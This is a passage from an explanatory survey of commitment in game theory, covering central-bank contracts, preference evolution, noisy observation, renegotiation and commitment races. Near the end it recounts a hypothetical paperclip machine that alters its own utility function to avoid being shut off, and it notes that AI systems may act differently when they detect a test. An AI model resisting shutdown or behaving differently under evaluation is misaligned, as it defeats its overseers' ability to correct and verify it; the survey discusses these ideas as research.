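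An outdated penalty can do harm. The expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by (k − 1)² under Walsh's original penalty and by k² under no commitment, so the penalty helps only if k is above one half. If k fell to 0, there would be no temptation left to correct, but the penalty would still push average inflation down to −1. The expected loss would then be 3, compared with 2 without the contract.

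A written rule also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't adjust when society's preferences change. Suppose k stays at 1 but society comes to care three times as much about output, so that w rises to 3. Inflation should now absorb three quarters of each shock. Under the old rule it still absorbs half, which gives a loss of 7, while the best policy gives a loss of 6. A banker who shares society's new weight but still aims at natural output would also achieve a loss of 6, and no one would need to rewrite a rule.

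Rogoff's banker becomes useful again when the temptation varies and no arrangement can adjust to it. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood study an economy in which wage setters learn something about a supply shock before they sign contracts. We can add this to the model by splitting the shock into a part with variance 1, which the public sees before it forms its expectations, and a part with variance 4, which comes as a surprise. With w and k back at 1, the lowest possible loss under a banker with society's preferences and a fixed penalty is 5. Choosing a banker with a weight of about 0.53 on output, and reducing the penalty to match, lowers the loss to 4.47. The best rule that responds only to the surprise would lower it to 4, but society may be unable to write or enforce that rule.

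In this model, therefore, neither preference change nor policy commitment is always better. The best rule beats Rogoff's banker by 3 to 3.47, but Rogoff's banker beats a zero-inflation rule by 3.47 to 5, and a banker with the right output target matches the best rule exactly. The result depends on which preference changes and which policies society can put in place.

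## What other agents can observe and believe

Rogoff's banker lowers expected inflation only because the public knows what the banker wants, and the firm with a taste for sales loses money if its rival doesn't know about that taste. Similarly, in the attack game, a defender's willingness to retaliate deters attackers only if they know about it. Suppose attackers can't tell which defenders would retaliate and know only the share who would. They then attack everyone if that share is below one half and choose to attack no one if it is above.

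A single defender does not gain by installing a device or acquiring a taste for retaliation, whether attackers generally stay away or attack everyone. If there is a 10 percent chance of an unpreventable attack and attackers otherwise stay away, a defender that would retaliate expects a payoff of 9.1, while one that would yield expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If attackers attack everyone, yielding is also better.

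A successful bluffer also gets 9.6, so every defender would like to fake the change instead of making it. Inspection can remove this temptation even if it isn't very good, because a bluffer has much more to lose than to gain. If attackers see through a bluff with probability d and attack whenever they do, bluffing is worth 9.6 − 3.6d. A real commitment that attackers always recognise is worth more than bluffing once d exceeds about 14 percent.

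### Preferences that spread when others can see them

Economists have used evolutionary models to study preferences that others can observe. In these models, each individual acts on its own preferences, but a separate material payoff, often called fitness, determines which preferences become more common. This payoff plays a role similar to that of the original values.

In "Evolution of Preferences" (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya considered a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game. Any preferences over outcomes can arise. Each player sees the other's preferences with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is. An outcome is stable, roughly, if a few newcomers with different preferences cannot displace it. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, and Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple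 Populations*, summarise the results:

- **Full observability (p = 1).** Only efficient outcomes can be stable. In a symmetric game, a strategy is efficient if no other strategy pays more when both players use it.
- **No observability (p = 0).** Self-interested behaviour wins, and a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game.
- **Partial observability.** For outcomes without randomisation, efficiency is still necessary when p is close to 1, and Nash equilibrium is still necessary when p is close to 0. But even a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, can become unstable at a very small p.

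The prisoner's dilemma shows how a small chance of recognition can matter. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator when only one player defects. At first everyone defects and gets 2. Then a few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes and cooperate only when they see that the other player is also a newcomer. They get 2 against the defectors. Against each other they average 2 + p, because each cooperates with probability p, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The newcomers do better than the defectors at any p above zero. Economists call this a "secret handshake".

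The example relies on a glimpse that reveals the other player's preferences completely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal is instead almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often players receive it.

Visibility also doesn't guarantee that deterrence will spread. Attackers and defenders have different roles, so they are better modelled as two populations, as Tu and Juang do. They found that, with full observability, any strict Nash equilibrium in this setting is stable if no other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. "Attack and yield" meets both conditions. It can persist if attackers have come to prefer attacking no matter what they observe about the defender, because a defender with a visible taste for retaliation then gets a payoff of 1 instead of 6.

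### A small distortion almost always pays

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) studied games in which players choose an amount from a continuous range, such as how much to produce. They proved that in almost every such game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's true payoff, the player benefits from some non-zero distortion if others can see it. Selection by material payoff will therefore not eliminate these distortions.

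The two firms from earlier show why. Suppose the first firm has a taste for sales worth only 0.3 per unit. If the rival doesn't know, the first firm sells 4.15 instead of 4 and its profit falls from 16 to 15.98. If the rival does know, it cuts its own output to 3.9, the first firm sells 4.2, and the first firm's profit rises to 16.38. A small departure from the best output barely lowers the first firm's profit, while the rival's cut in output raises it by much more.

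The same reasoning implies that a player benefits from hiring a delegate with somewhat different preferences in almost every game of this kind. The reasoning does not apply to games with only a few separate options, such as the attack game, where a taste for retaliation below 5 has no effect.

Heifetz and colleagues also let players observe each other's tastes with a random error of limited size. In an example much like the two firms, the population still did not settle on maximising profit. When the products are nearly identical, their formula gives a taste of about 2.4 per unit in the market used here. Each firm then earns about 11.5, compared with 16 if neither had the taste. This is far from the efficient outcome that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model selects, partly because the only kind of taste that can arise here doesn't let firms recognise each other and cut output together.

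### When the ability to deceive evolves too

A blush that reveals a lie, as in Frank's argument, is valuable only while liars cannot fake honesty. If people reward a signal of trustworthiness, untrustworthy people have a reason to copy it. Heller and Mohlin (2019) model this in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Each individual has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce the individual's payoff more. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make it believe whatever the deceiver chooses about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if both have the same level, each sees the other's preferences.

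In almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable even here, and in a stable population everyone has the lowest level of sophistication. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher level by the chance that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level, and call the smallest such ratio the effective cost of deception. When players can punish deviation, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than this cost.

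In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gains 1. Suppose a higher level of sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and lets it deceive others half the time. The loss per successful deception is 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so deception is worthwhile. A deceiver that cooperates when its trick fails averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 = 3.2, compared with 3 for an honest cooperator. If the higher level lowers the payoff by 0.6 instead, the deceiver averages 2.9 and honesty survives. The model favors honesty in one respect, since it assumes that equally sophisticated individuals can always read each other. Heller and Mohlin stress that results in this field depend critically on such assumptions.

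Recognition matters less if agents can choose their partners. Wang and Wu found that "parochial" types, who care only about interactions with their own kind and want to maximize the pair's total payoff in them, do at least as well as any rival type even when preferences are hidden. They do this by leaving bad matches and finding each other. A defender can't rely on this mechanism because it cannot choose its attackers.

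All these models describe selection among types, not a deliberate choice by one agent. The newcomers with the secret handshake gain only by meeting one another. If only one agent adopted their preferences, it would meet only defectors and get 2, as before. Selection also depends on average results over many encounters, in which opponents have learned how each visible type behaves. An agent considering a change may face one opponent once and has to guess what that opponent will believe. The models also give no reason to prefer preference change to policy commitment, because a visible policy of cooperating with anyone who has the same policy would spread for the same reason as the newcomers' preferences.

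### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, illustrate this result with a game in which a leader chooses S or C, then a follower receives a signal of that choice and also chooses S or C. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's comes first.

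| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.8, 2.4 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Leader plays C | 6.4, 3.2 | 3.2, 4.8 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the signal is always right, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.8. If the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, a follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat a reading of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then get 6.4 by switching to C, so the follower's certainty would be unjustified. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for both to play C, which gives the leader 3.2.

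The restriction to choices without randomisation is crucial. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the original one when the noise is small. With 1 percent noise, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a correct report of a rare move or a false report of the usual one, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously and answers with C about half the time. This removes the leader's incentive to play C more often, and the leader's expected payoff is 4.78. With 10 percent noise it is still 4.6. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found more generally that small noise leaves at least one subgame perfect outcome nearly unchanged in almost all games.

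Huck and Müller tested the predictions on students, with 20 leaders in each of three groups playing five rounds against changing opponents. With no noise, 15 leaders chose S in the first round and 14 in the last. The number rose from 13 to 19 with 1 percent noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10 percent noise. Noise made leaders less likely to commit at first, but they committed more often with experience, contrary to Bagwell's prediction.

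Like noise, a small cost of observing the leader's action can remove the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it were invisible. A follower who already expects a particular move won't pay to confirm it. Commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves this value when followers can buy more or less precise signals.

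The danger for the defender is an attacker so sure the threat is real that it ignores signs of a bluff. This is less likely if attackers know that some defenders are bound and others are not, because an attacker that is unsure which kind it faces has a reason to look for signs and act on them.

### Checking a utility function, a policy or a way of deciding

An attacker mainly needs to know what the defender will do after an attack. If the defender relies on a device, the attacker can check whether the device works and whether anyone can switch it off. If software carries out the defender's policy, the attacker might run a copy of the program on a simulated attack. Either check covers only the situations the attacker thought to examine.

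An attacker who knew the defender's utility function could also predict what the defender would do in cases nobody listed. But a utility function is harder to verify than a policy, because conduct alone does not reveal how an agent ranks outcomes. People's facial expressions reveal some of their preferences, but a machine need not show any such signs. To verify what an updateless agent will do, the attacker would have to know its method, its values and the prior beliefs it uses to score policies, and then repeat the calculation. So for a single threat, a simple policy is probably the easiest of the three to check.

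In repeated dealings, others can respond to an agent's conduct without inspecting the agent itself. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted their strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 percent of runs. When one learner tried to raise the total payoff and keep the two payoffs similar, most pairs cooperated, even though the selfish learner responded only to its partner's strategy. Others have less conduct to learn from in deterrence, because potential attackers never see retaliation while the threat is working.

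Programs that read each other's source code can make commitments visible in a single encounter. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. One simple program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If one side alters its program to gain an advantage, the other side's program defects. Neither side needs to know what the other wants. However, even an extra comment in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied more robust programs that simulate each other and so don't require an exact match.

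Source code reveals less about an AI system that learned its behaviour from data. The code may do little more than multiply large tables of numbers, and those tables may contain nothing recognisable as a utility function. A simulation shows how the system responds to a test, but the system may act differently if it can tell the test from a real attack. The inspector also needs assurance that the inspected system will be the one that acts later, with the same instructions and no hidden way to switch back.

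### AI agents with visible limits

A visible restriction on an AI agent can make cooperation credible even when its user's preferences remain private. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose an AI agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect. Each side sees which AI the other has chosen. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other side is likely enough to do so. A selfish person can choose the moral AI to pass as a conditional cooperator, but that AI will still cooperate.

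In their numerical example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperation without AI requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators, but with moral AI some cooperation occurs once they make up more than a sixth.

But the commitment is just as visible to people who want to exploit it. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 percent of them choose moral AI. Conditional cooperators then average a material payoff of 1.16, while selfish people average 1.80. If higher payoffs make a type more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth and use of moral AI dies out.

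If people always see the other side's AI and its restriction never fails, moral AI stops being attractive when conditional cooperators fall to 17 percent of the population. That threshold rises to about 21 percent if people see the AI only 80 percent of the time. It drops to about 16 percent if everyone sees the AI but its restriction fails 10 percent of the time, because users keep most of their credibility and occasionally regain the option to defect.

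Real systems do not yet offer the visibility that the model assumes. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents. It requires each agent to publish a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do.

Users of moral AI are vulnerable because their policy is to cooperate with everyone they meet. Ao and Wu found that when people can decline to interact after seeing the other side's AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people then earn no more than conditional cooperators, but in other equilibria they keep their advantage.

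## Which commitment survives renegotiation

Renegotiation means agreeing, after a commitment is in place, to drop or alter it because both sides then prefer to. If the defender retaliates against an attack, the attacker gets −4 and the defender gets 1, while if the defender yields, the attacker gets 4 and the defender gets 6. Once the attack has happened, the two sides can therefore gain a combined 13 by calling off the retaliation. The commitment does not deter an attacker that expects such an agreement on good terms, even if the attacker sees the commitment perfectly.

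### A settlement offer after the attack

Suppose the attacker, after attacking, can make one final offer to pay the defender x in return for no retaliation. If the defender accepts, the attacker gets 4 − x and the defender gets 6 + x. If the defender refuses, it does whatever its preferences or its commitment lead it to do.

A defender with a taste for retaliation worth t gets 6 + x if it accepts a payment of x and 1 + t if it retaliates, so it accepts if x is at least t − 5. The attacker offers exactly that and keeps 9 − t, so t must reach 9, instead of 5 as before, to make attacking unprofitable. With a taste of 6, the attacker pays 1 and keeps 3. The defender ends up with 7, more than the 6 it would have had without the taste but well short of the 10 it wanted.

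A taste for retaliating above 9 is too strong, so only a taste of exactly 9 still works. A distaste for yielding works better. If it lowers the payoff from yielding by d, the defender again refuses any offer below d − 5, and d must again be at least 9. But a distaste for yielding does not raise the value of retaliating, so d can be 12 or 20 without giving the defender a reason to want an attack. The distaste must also apply to yielding in return for payment, or an attacker could buy off the defender with a token sum.

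### A device that both sides can switch off

Suppose instead that the defender keeps its original values but has a device that will retaliate unless both sides agree to switch it off. Like the attacker, the defender wants the device off, since retaliation would reduce its payoff by 5. An attacker with the final word can therefore demand 5 from the defender in exchange for agreeing to switch it off, rather than paying for the defender's consent. The attacker ends up with 9 and the defender with 1, compared with the 6 the defender would have had without the device.

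The result is less harsh if the defender has some bargaining power. Let b be the defender's share of the 13 that the two sides gain by settling. The attacker gets −4 + 13(1 − b) and the defender gets 1 + 13b.

| Defender's share of the gain | Does attacking pay? | Is the defender better off than with no device? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38% | Yes | No |
| Between 38% and 69% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 69% | No | Yes |

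An even split leaves the attacker with 2.5, so it attacks. If the defender had a taste for retaliating of 6, the same split would leave the attacker with −0.5, and any taste above 5 would deter it. A defender that would enjoy retaliating loses less if the talks fail, so it can hold out for more.

If the defender can switch off the device without anyone else's consent, the defender will do so after an attack, so the device is useless. A device that nobody can switch off deters as before, but it also retaliates against an attacker that made a mistake and would gladly compensate the defender.

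### A policy with a price in it

A defender can keep its original values and adopt the policy "retaliate if attacked, unless the attacker pays at least 4". An attacker that pays 4 ends up with 0, and one that offers less gets −4, so no attacker can gain. A minimum slightly above 4 would make every attack a loss.

An updateless defender would choose this price on its own. With any minimum x below 4, the attacker attacks and pays x, and the defender gets 6 + x, which is less than 10. The policy also helps if the attacker attacks by mistake. The attacker would then pay up to 8 to avoid retaliation, so a deal is possible, and a payment of 4 leaves the defender with 10, as in peace. With a 10 percent chance of such a mistake, the defender's expected payoff is 10, compared with 9.1 from a device that nobody can stop. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues also fix the terms of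 a settlement before any conflict starts.

The policy has to cover offers explicitly. A defender that resolved only to "retaliate if attacked" might treat "attacked, and offered 3" as a new situation, in which accepting brings 9 and retaliating brings 1. Retaliating would then mean giving up 8, compared with 5 without the offer, so the temptation to accept is stronger. The policy must also count the attacker's net transfer, because otherwise the attacker could hand over 4 and extort it back a week later.

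Attackers must also believe the policy, although they need not be certain of it. Suppose an attacker thinks the defender will hold to its price with probability q and will otherwise settle for nothing. The attacker's expected payoff from offering nothing is then 4(1 − q) − 4q, which is negative when q is above one half, the same threshold as in the game without offers. An attacker who doubts that resolve can bind a rational agent will put q close to zero.

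A distaste for yielding worth exactly 9 would produce the same responses to these offers as the policy does. The settlement fails because the agent won't yield for less than 4, and either a changed preference or a policy can set that minimum.

### Contracts that the parties can tear up

The defender can renegotiate without the attacker. Suppose the defender signs a contract to forfeit 6 to a third party if it yields after an attack. Yielding would then bring 0 and retaliating 1, so the threat seems credible. But after an attack, the third party expects nothing, because the defender is about to retaliate. If the defender pays it 1 to cancel the contract and then yields, the third party gains 1 and the defender gets 5 instead of 1. An attacker that foresees this will attack. The house buyer's bet in Schelling's example has the same weakness.

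Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) argue in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that a contract changes the outcome of a game by making a player willing to do something costly at a point that play is not supposed to reach. If play reaches that point, the player and the third party can gain jointly by rewriting the contract. If nothing hinders them, only the subgame perfect outcome remains, in which the attacker attacks and the defender yields. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment, which a firm cannot undo by agreement, and notes that most earlier work on delegation, including Fershtman and Judd's, ignored renegotiation.

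Secrecy weakens a commitment less than renegotiation does. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can commit anyone. Judged by Nash equilibrium outcomes, it cannot if everybody knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and if the agent and its employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail, and showed that terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit it. Even when the conditions hold, the Nash equilibrium outcomes include some that Selten's test rules out. According to later work that Gerratana and Koçkesen cite, secret contracts can support all of them if nobody can renegotiate. With a secret but unbreakable contract, the attack game can therefore end in either deterrence or an attack.

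### When the third party cannot see enough

Renegotiation can fail if one party to the contract knows something that the other does not. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The competitor sees the contract before deciding whether to enter, and the firm and its workers can renegotiate afterwards. If they have the same information, the contract cannot deter entry. If the firm has by then learned something about its payoffs that the workers don't know, the contract can still deter entry. Dewatripont observed that such differences in information usually hurt parties who want to share risk, but can help those who want to commit against outsiders.

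Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) allowed for more secrecy. As Gerratana and Koçkesen describe their model, an employer publicly offers an agent a contract, which the two may then secretly change. The agent then privately learns something about the payoffs and may quit. If it stays, it plays against a rival whose move it cannot see. The public contract has commitment value in only some of these games, depending on whether each side becomes more or less aggressive in response to a more aggressive rival, and on whether one side's action helps or harms the other.

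In Gerratana and Koçkesen's own model, the third party cannot see what the opponent did. In one of their examples, a small ultimatum game, the proposer can make a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a high one, worth 3. Rejection gives the responder nothing, so it would accept either, and the proposer makes the low offer. Suppose the responder signs a contract to pay a third party 1 if it accepts an offer and nothing if it rejects one. Accepting the low offer would now leave the responder with nothing, so it loses nothing by rejecting it. The proposer expects a rejection and makes the high offer instead, and the responder keeps 2 after paying the third party.

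If the low offer came anyway, the responder and the third party would both gain by cutting the fee to 0.5. But the third party cannot see the offer, and a responder with a high offer would ask for the same discount even though the third party is then due the full 1. The third party therefore refuses if it suspects that the offer was high. The equilibrium depends on this suspicion, though Gerratana and Koçkesen show that their results hold with minor changes under a stricter standard for what the third party may reasonably believe.

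The arrangement fails in another of their games, where the player must threaten the same action whatever the opponent does. The third party then expects the same fee either way, so any larger fixed payment is a sure gain. It therefore accepts a new contract without knowing what the opponent did, and the threat is no longer credible.

In markets where one firm chooses its output before the other, their results favour the follower. In the earlier market, where the price is 12 minus total output, the leader sells 6 and a follower without a contract sells 3 and earns 9. Their theorem implies that the follower could use a renegotiable contract to hold the leader to 4. The follower would then also sell 4 and earn 16, before paying the third party. But the theorem also allows many other outcomes and does not determine which will occur.

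### A threat with exceptions

The third party may see the attack but not know how much retaliating would hurt the victim. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, analyse this case with a firm that may fight a new competitor or accommodate it. Only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and fighting hurts it more when they are high. A contract that makes the firm fight only when its costs are low survives renegotiation, but one that makes it fight in both cases does not. The surviving contract keeps the competitor out if the chance of low costs is above two thirds.

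The attack game works the same way. Suppose retaliation leaves the defender with 1 in ordinary circumstances, which have a probability of 60 percent, and with −90 in bad ones. Only the defender knows which circumstances apply. It signs a contract to forfeit 20 if it yields, which reduces its payoff from yielding to −14. If attacked, it then retaliates in ordinary circumstances, but yields and pays the forfeit in bad ones. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so it stays away.

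Suppose an attack comes in ordinary circumstances. Yielding is worth 6 to the defender and retaliating 1, so the defender would pay up to 5 to escape the contract. The third party turns the offer down because it expects 0.4 × 20 = 8 from leaving the contract alone. The offer doesn't reveal that circumstances are ordinary, since a defender in bad circumstances would be even keener to pay 5 instead of 20. A penalty of 6 would also make the defender retaliate in ordinary circumstances, but the third party would then expect only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and might well accept 3 to cancel.

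Gerratana and Koçkesen draw the general lesson that a credible contract has to let the player do what it prefers when keeping the threat would hurt most. They apply this to economic policy, where a government gains most from extra inflation or a bigger deficit when unemployment is high. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) extends the analysis to other games with private information.

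Limiting when a contract can be renegotiated can also protect it. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers owners of two competing firms who can see and renegotiate their managers' contracts, but only until those contracts become common knowledge. It finds that the contracts keep their strategic value and that the owners can even use them to maximize their joint profit. In the market above, each firm would then earn 18, compared with about 11.5 when both owners hire managers with a taste for sales.

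### Who enforces the central banker's contract

Walsh's contract penalises a central banker for inflation, but the government that enforces the penalty is itself tempted to inflate. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that such contracts do not overcome the inconsistency but "merely relocate it". Once people have signed wage agreements, the government has a reason to waive the penalty, and the public foresees this. McCallum also doubted that the remedy was necessary, since a central bank could choose not to give in to the temptation even if it had no means of binding itself.

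Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned this objection into a model in which changing the contract is costly. Rotondi (2000), in a reply with a similar title, sets it out step by step:

1. The government announces a penalty of 2f for each point of inflation.
2. The public forms its expectations.
3. The government decides which penalty actually to apply. Departing from the announcement costs it φ times the square of the change in f.
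4. The central banker sets inflation.

With the same weights as in the earlier central bank model and no shocks, the right penalty is f = 1, which would bring inflation to zero, but inflation instead settles at 1/(1 + 4φ).

| Cost of changing the contract, φ | Announced f | Applied f | Inflation | Patience needed for zero inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
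| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The government announces a harsher penalty than it needs and then applies a milder one, and the public expects this. Higher costs of renegotiation reduce inflation, but only an infinite cost eliminates it.

The last column concerns a government that faces the same choice in every period and could rely on its reputation. It gives the smallest weight on next period's loss, relative to this period's, at which keeping inflation at zero is worthwhile. Delegation raises this number when changing the banker's terms is costly. If the public stops trusting a government with φ = 1, inflation rises only to 0.2, whereas without delegation it would rise to 1, so the punishment for cheating is milder and discourages it less. Jensen concluded that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy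 unchanged, and only when changing the banker's terms costs nothing.

Rotondi answered that the model leaves out the central banker's own reputation. If the banker is known for hitting an announced target, the government gains less by tampering with the contract, so the cost of changing it has to be high but need not be prohibitive. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, defended the contracts by tracing the costs of renegotiation to political institutions, which can slow it down, reduce the gains from it or prevent it. Persson and Tabellini had argued that the cost only has to be high for as long as existing wage agreements last. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed for new monetary rules relies on the same idea.

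Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, made a stronger objection than McCallum's. If nothing commits the government when it designs the contract, it will not choose the ideal one, and the contract it does choose leads back to the inflation it wanted to avoid. As in Jensen's model, the government's aversion to changing the contract solves this only if that aversion is infinite.

### Whose values decide

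Some economists thought that Rogoff's inflation-averse banker escaped McCallum's objection. Alesina wrote in 1995 that it is harder to dismiss such a banker than to go back on an announcement. Rotondi replied that this assumes something deters dismissal, and that the same deterrent would protect Walsh's contract. A banker who sincerely dislikes inflation will not reopen the matter, but that dislike does not stop a government with different values from replacing the banker.

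The same is true of a defender that hires a delegate with a strong distaste for yielding. The delegate would turn down a settlement of 3, but an owner who can dismiss the delegate after the attack will do so, because settling is worth 9 to the owner and retaliating only 1. A defender that has changed its own preferences has no such owner, so an attacker must satisfy the new preferences or face retaliation. The more demanding those preferences are, the better the commitment survives renegotiation. A taste of 6 gives way for a payment of 1, while a distaste of 12 does not give way for 4.

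A defender that commits to a policy keeps its original values, and the outcome depends on whether it judges offers from the standpoint of before or after the attack. A defender that reconsiders after the attack will accept almost any offer. An updateless defender asks which response to offers would have been best before the attack. By that standard, a settlement worth 3 is 1 worse than peace, even though it is 8 better than retaliating.

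## Which commitment can be exploited

A commitment that survives renegotiation stops others from talking an agent out of its plan, but they may still be able to exploit the commitment. They can force the agent into a commitment that suits them, trigger one it has already made, or make an incompatible commitment of their own. All three can happen whether the agent changed its preferences or adopted a policy, though sometimes more easily in one case than the other.

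### Forcing the change itself

Miller and colleagues imagined a villain with a neuroscanner who can make an agent give up its values by threatening everything those values rank highly. Suppose a much stronger party could reduce the agent's payoff from 10 to 0. By its present values, the agent should accept any change that leaves it with more than 0, including a new desire to give away nine tenths of what it has. Someone who only demanded money would have to repeat the threat each time, but an agent that now wants to pay will keep paying without further threats.

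The villain needs the scanner because, without it, the defender could pretend to change its values. So the same visibility that lets a desire to retaliate deter attackers also makes the defender worth coercing. If the villain can inspect policies instead, it can demand that the defender hand control to a machine that always yields. The defender would then lose as much as if its values had changed, but it would keep its original preferences.

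Coercion can also be less direct. In a story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, programmers consider turning off a paperclip-making machine that has reached human-level intelligence. To survive, it visibly gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function. Later it divides the weight equally between paperclips, the programmers and humanity, so that outsiders won't want to turn it off either. Anyone who can threaten to kill many people can now blackmail the machine, which would not have worked when it wanted only paperclips. Its new concern for people therefore has the opposite effect to a surrogate goal. The machine responds by giving itself an enormous aversion to giving in to blackmail.

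A threat can work even when the machine thinks it is almost certainly false. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips throughout it unless the machine meets a demand. If the machine thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, it will give up a million paperclips to save more than 10¹⁸. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could stop caring about the unlikely harms used in such threats, or come to value revenge on people who make them. It could also adopt a rule against giving in. Either way, the machine has to recognise these threats without becoming careless about dangers that are unlikely but real.

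### Setting off a commitment that others know about

Suppose a third party would gain 5 from a fight between the attacker and the defender, and can stage an attack that looks like the attacker's work but would lose 1 by doing so. If the defender retaliates after every apparent attack, the third party has a net gain of 4 from staging one.

A policy can require evidence before retaliation. Suppose the defender retaliates only if an inquiry blames the attacker, which happens after 80 percent of the attacker's real attacks and 10 percent of those staged by a third party. A real attack is then worth 4 − 8 × 0.8 = −2.4 to the attacker, and staging one is worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 to the third party, so neither has a reason to act.

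If the defender has a taste for retaliation worth 6, the result depends on whom it enjoys hitting. If it enjoys hitting back at anyone, it gets 7 from retaliating and 6 from yielding, so it gains nothing from investigating who attacked and is easy to provoke. If it enjoys punishing only the guilty, it gets 7 from hitting the real attacker and 1 from hitting an innocent party, so it retaliates only when it is more than five-sixths sure who was responsible.

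Opponents can exploit that caution by staging enough attacks to keep the defender in doubt. If half of all apparent attacks are staged, this defender yields unless it holds an inquiry. A finding of guilt would be right eight times out of nine, which is enough for the defender to retaliate. But after an attack, the defender would accept a loss of at most 0.15 to hold the inquiry, because it no longer counts the value of deterrence. An updateless defender would accept a much larger loss, since a policy of holding inquiries prevents attacks.

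The third party could also pay the attacker to start a real fight. The attacker loses 4 in a fight, so a payment slightly above 4 is enough, and a third party that gains 5 from the fight can afford it. An inquiry wouldn't prevent this, because it would correctly blame the attacker and so bring about the fight. Offering to settle for 4 wouldn't help either, because the attacker would get 0 from settling and, with the payment, more than 0 from fighting.

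Honesty can be used against an agent in a similar way. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it isn't sure. A machine known to be incapable of lying will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the machine loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest machine loses 5 on average, while a known liar loses only 2 because the attacker learns nothing from its statements.

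An honest machine could also limit its loss to 2 by always refusing to say whether its castle is strong or weak. It would have to adopt that policy before learning which it is, because a machine that knows its castle is strong does better by saying so, and a distaste for lying gives it no reason to stay silent.

### Racing to commit first

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still swerve. If both throw their wheels away before looking, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences generally face this danger. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. Who counts as first depends on what the agents know about each other,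 not on clock time. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too.

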